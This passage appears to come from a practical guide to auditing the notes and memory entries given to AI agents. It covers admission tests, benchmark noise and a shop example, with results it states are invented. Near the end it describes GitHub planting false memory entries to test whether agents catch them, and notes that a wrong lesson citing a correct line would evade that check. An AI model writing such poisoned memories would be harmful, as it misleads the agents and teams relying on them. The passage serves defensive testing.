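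| | ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tang, DeepSeek-V3.1 | A-Mem, GPT-4o mini | Tang, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful notes among those admitted | 7.9% | 3.6% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Gain | 10.8 points | 12.9 points | 9.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Failure rate | 11.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 6.2% |
| Damage | 3.3 points | 1.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.8 points |

In tests on models that are now old, the method roughly halved the share of harmful notes without reducing the benefit of the notes it admitted. "Harmful" here means that a note lowered scores on held-out tasks, not that the agent did something dangerous, so the 3.6% is not an estimate of safety risk.

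The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Harmful notes among those admitted |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% |
| No attempt to narrow notes that fail | 4.4% |
| No monitoring after admission | 6.5% |
| No tasks the agent could already do | 8.1% |
| No target cases | 8.2% |
| A language model judges the outcomes | 9.4% |
| No cases built to break the note | 10.6% |

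The full method uses only tasks whose outcome a program can check, for example by looking in a database afterwards. The most important result for ordinary teams is that the share of harmful notes more than doubled when a language model judged the outcomes instead. A program can easily check a refund, but not the tone of an email to an angry customer. People will have to judge the results for notes about things like tone, and the team shouldn't expect the same error rate.

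The number of runs required is another limit. Each note needs at least 80 runs, 40 with it and 40 without it, unless several notes can be compared against the same runs without notes. Testing a hundred notes could take 8,000 runs, which is a good reason to test only those that guard against serious harm, affect many tasks or look likely to cause trouble.

Passing is also weak evidence about situations that the tests don't resemble. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of their test, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of cases the test generates. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out occasional failures.

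### How noise limits an audit

Running one large benchmark with all the notes, then again with some removed, often fails to show whether the removed notes mattered, because outcomes can change between identical runs. In IBM's repeated runs, about 32 of 168 tasks changed outcome with nothing altered.

Suppose each of those 32 tasks is equally likely to change from failure to success or the other way, independently of the rest. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of:

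√32 ≈ 5.7 tasks

If the two versions were equally good, their scores would differ by no more than about 11 tasks (1.96 × 5.7) in 95% of comparisons, so a single comparison can detect only a difference larger than that, or about 6.6 percentage points. An effect would need to be about 16 tasks to have an 80% chance of being detected. Running both versions repeatedly and comparing the averages makes smaller effects detectable, but the improvement is slow.

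| Runs of each version | Difference that stands out from chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 11 tasks (6.6 points) |
| 4 | About 6 tasks (3.3 points) |
| 16 | About 3 tasks (1.7 points) |

By this calculation, Jayaram and colleagues' noise threshold of about five tasks is too low for a single comparison, since chance would produce a difference of six or more about 38% of the time. The six-task gain from IBM's one-off guidelines could easily be luck, but the 16-task gain from the full set probably isn't. The true noise may be smaller, because the totals for IBM's repeated runs differed by only one to three tasks. But IBM ran each of those configurations just twice, which is too few to be sure.

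Changing a prompt's wording can also change results for reasons unrelated to the note. IBM saw results on closely related tasks move in opposite directions after unrelated edits. To control for this, a team can replace the note with an irrelevant one of similar length instead of deleting it, as Nakayashiki did with an irrelevant fact.

Notes about rare catastrophes are even harder to test. If an agent without the note would delete customer records on 1 task in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 runs without it to have a 95% chance of seeing even one deletion.

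The solution is to create the dangerous situation deliberately. To test a note about double refunds, the shop could build a fake payment service that pays the refund and then reports a timeout. Suppose the agent sends a second refund in 9 of 20 runs without the note and in none of 20 runs with it. If the note made no difference, the chance that all nine failures would occur in the runs without it would be about 1 in 1,600, so these 40 runs would be enough to show that the note works in this situation.

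Such a test doesn't measure how often refunds time out in practice. It also can't show that the note is reliable enough for a severe danger, because 20 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. If the agent never makes the mistake even without the note, the note may still be needed, because the test situation may not have been tempting enough.

### Test the shop's notes

The team decides to put the retry note through the admission test because it conflicts with another note and could cost money. The team leaves the other notes in place so that the test can reveal the conflict. These results are invented.

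| | Limit | Original note | Narrowed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cases solved without the note | – | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Target cases solved with the note | – | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| **Gain** | At least 3 points | 50 points | 50 points |
| **Failure rate** | At most 5% | 6 of 16 (38%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| **Damage** | At most 1 point | 1 of 16 (6.3 points) | 0 of 16 (0 points) |
| **Result** | | Reject | Accept |

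The target cases are lookups that time out, and the note clearly helps with them. The cases built to break it include refunds that time out after the money has gone through. In six cases, the agent pays the customer twice. The narrowed note reads, "If a lookup times out, send it again. If a refund times out, ask the payments team." Before accepting it, the team tests it on cases that did not guide the rewrite.

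Tang and colleagues designed their test for new notes. It seems reasonable to test an old note by removing it and comparing the results, but they did not try this. Since overlapping notes can make each other look unnecessary, the team should test its two notes about customer messages together, comparing results with both notes, with neither, and with the proposed replacement.

### Decide what to do with each note

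When a note causes harm, auditors have to decide whether its scope or its content is at fault. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this decision for teams of agents. The system reruns a task once with a single note and once with no notes. If the note lowers the score, a model checks whether the agent used it outside its stated scope. If so, the system can add an exception. Otherwise, the model looks for a specific mistake in the note, such as a missing step, and leaves the wording alone if it can't find one.

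The system tests each repair on the task that failed and on up to three earlier tasks. Accepting the first repair without these tests lowered the score from 29.2 to 26.3 on planning tasks and from 81.4 to 79.5 on coding tasks. This is modest evidence, from one small model, for retesting a note after editing it. Like the admission test, the method needs tasks that the team can safely rerun and score automatically. It also tests each note alone, so it can misjudge notes that work only together.

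For the shop, the decisions are:

| Note | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete customer records | Replace with an enforced check | The harm is severe and the database can block it |
| Retry after a timeout | Narrow | It helps with lookups but can cause double refunds |
| Never send a refund twice | Keep | It passed the constructed test, and the payment service can't yet detect repeats |
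| Check the order number, and make sure the order is theirs | Merge | They guard against closely related mistakes |
| Use the backup site for labels | Delete | The main site works and nobody knows of another reason |

Merging the two notes into "Make sure the order is theirs" wouldn't have prevented the February incident, in which both orders belonged to the same customer. A better version is "Before writing to a customer, check that the order is theirs and is the one they asked about." The team keeps both incidents in the record so that a later editor can see why the note has two parts.

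To replace the note about deleting records, the team removes the agent's permission to delete them, then tries a deletion from the agent's account to confirm that the database rejects it. The team should keep a short note with instructions for handling a rejected deletion.

### Review the notes again later

Many teams never update their instruction files. Dos Santos and colleagues found that 24 of 100 files had not changed since their creation, although the code in every one of those projects had. The problem may be worse in companies. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after being added.

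A change of model is a good time for a new audit, since a note's test results apply only to the setup that produced them. Monitoring can help between audits. Tang and colleagues' system keeps a running score of how often each admitted note fails to have its intended effect. If the score passes a limit, the agent stops receiving the note, but the note and its test results stay in an archive.

Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, is supposed to check each memory entry against the code before using it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes an entry stating that a version number must match in three files. The entry includes the reason and the exact line of code for the agent to read in each file. If those lines contradict the entry, the agent is encouraged to save a corrected version. If they support it and the entry is useful, the agent can save it again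 with a new date.

GitHub tested whether agents would catch false notes by planting entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found and corrected them, but does not say how many cases it tested. These entries were also fairly easy to detect. A wrong lesson that cites the right line would be harder to catch, because the line does not show why something failed.

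In a separate trial, real developers accepted 90% of the agent's proposed code changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. The difference is too large to be chance, but the trial compared the whole memory system with no memory, so it doesn't show whether checking citations helped.

Copilot also deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation, although the timer may restart when the agent validates and uses the entry. This is sensible for facts about code that changes every week, but it would be dangerous for failure notes about rare events. If no refund timed out for a month, the shop would lose its note about double refunds. Checking notes against the code has a similar weakness, because an agent might "correct" a warning about bad code to match the code. For failure notes, an expiry date should prompt the owner to review the note, and only the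 owner should be able to delete it.
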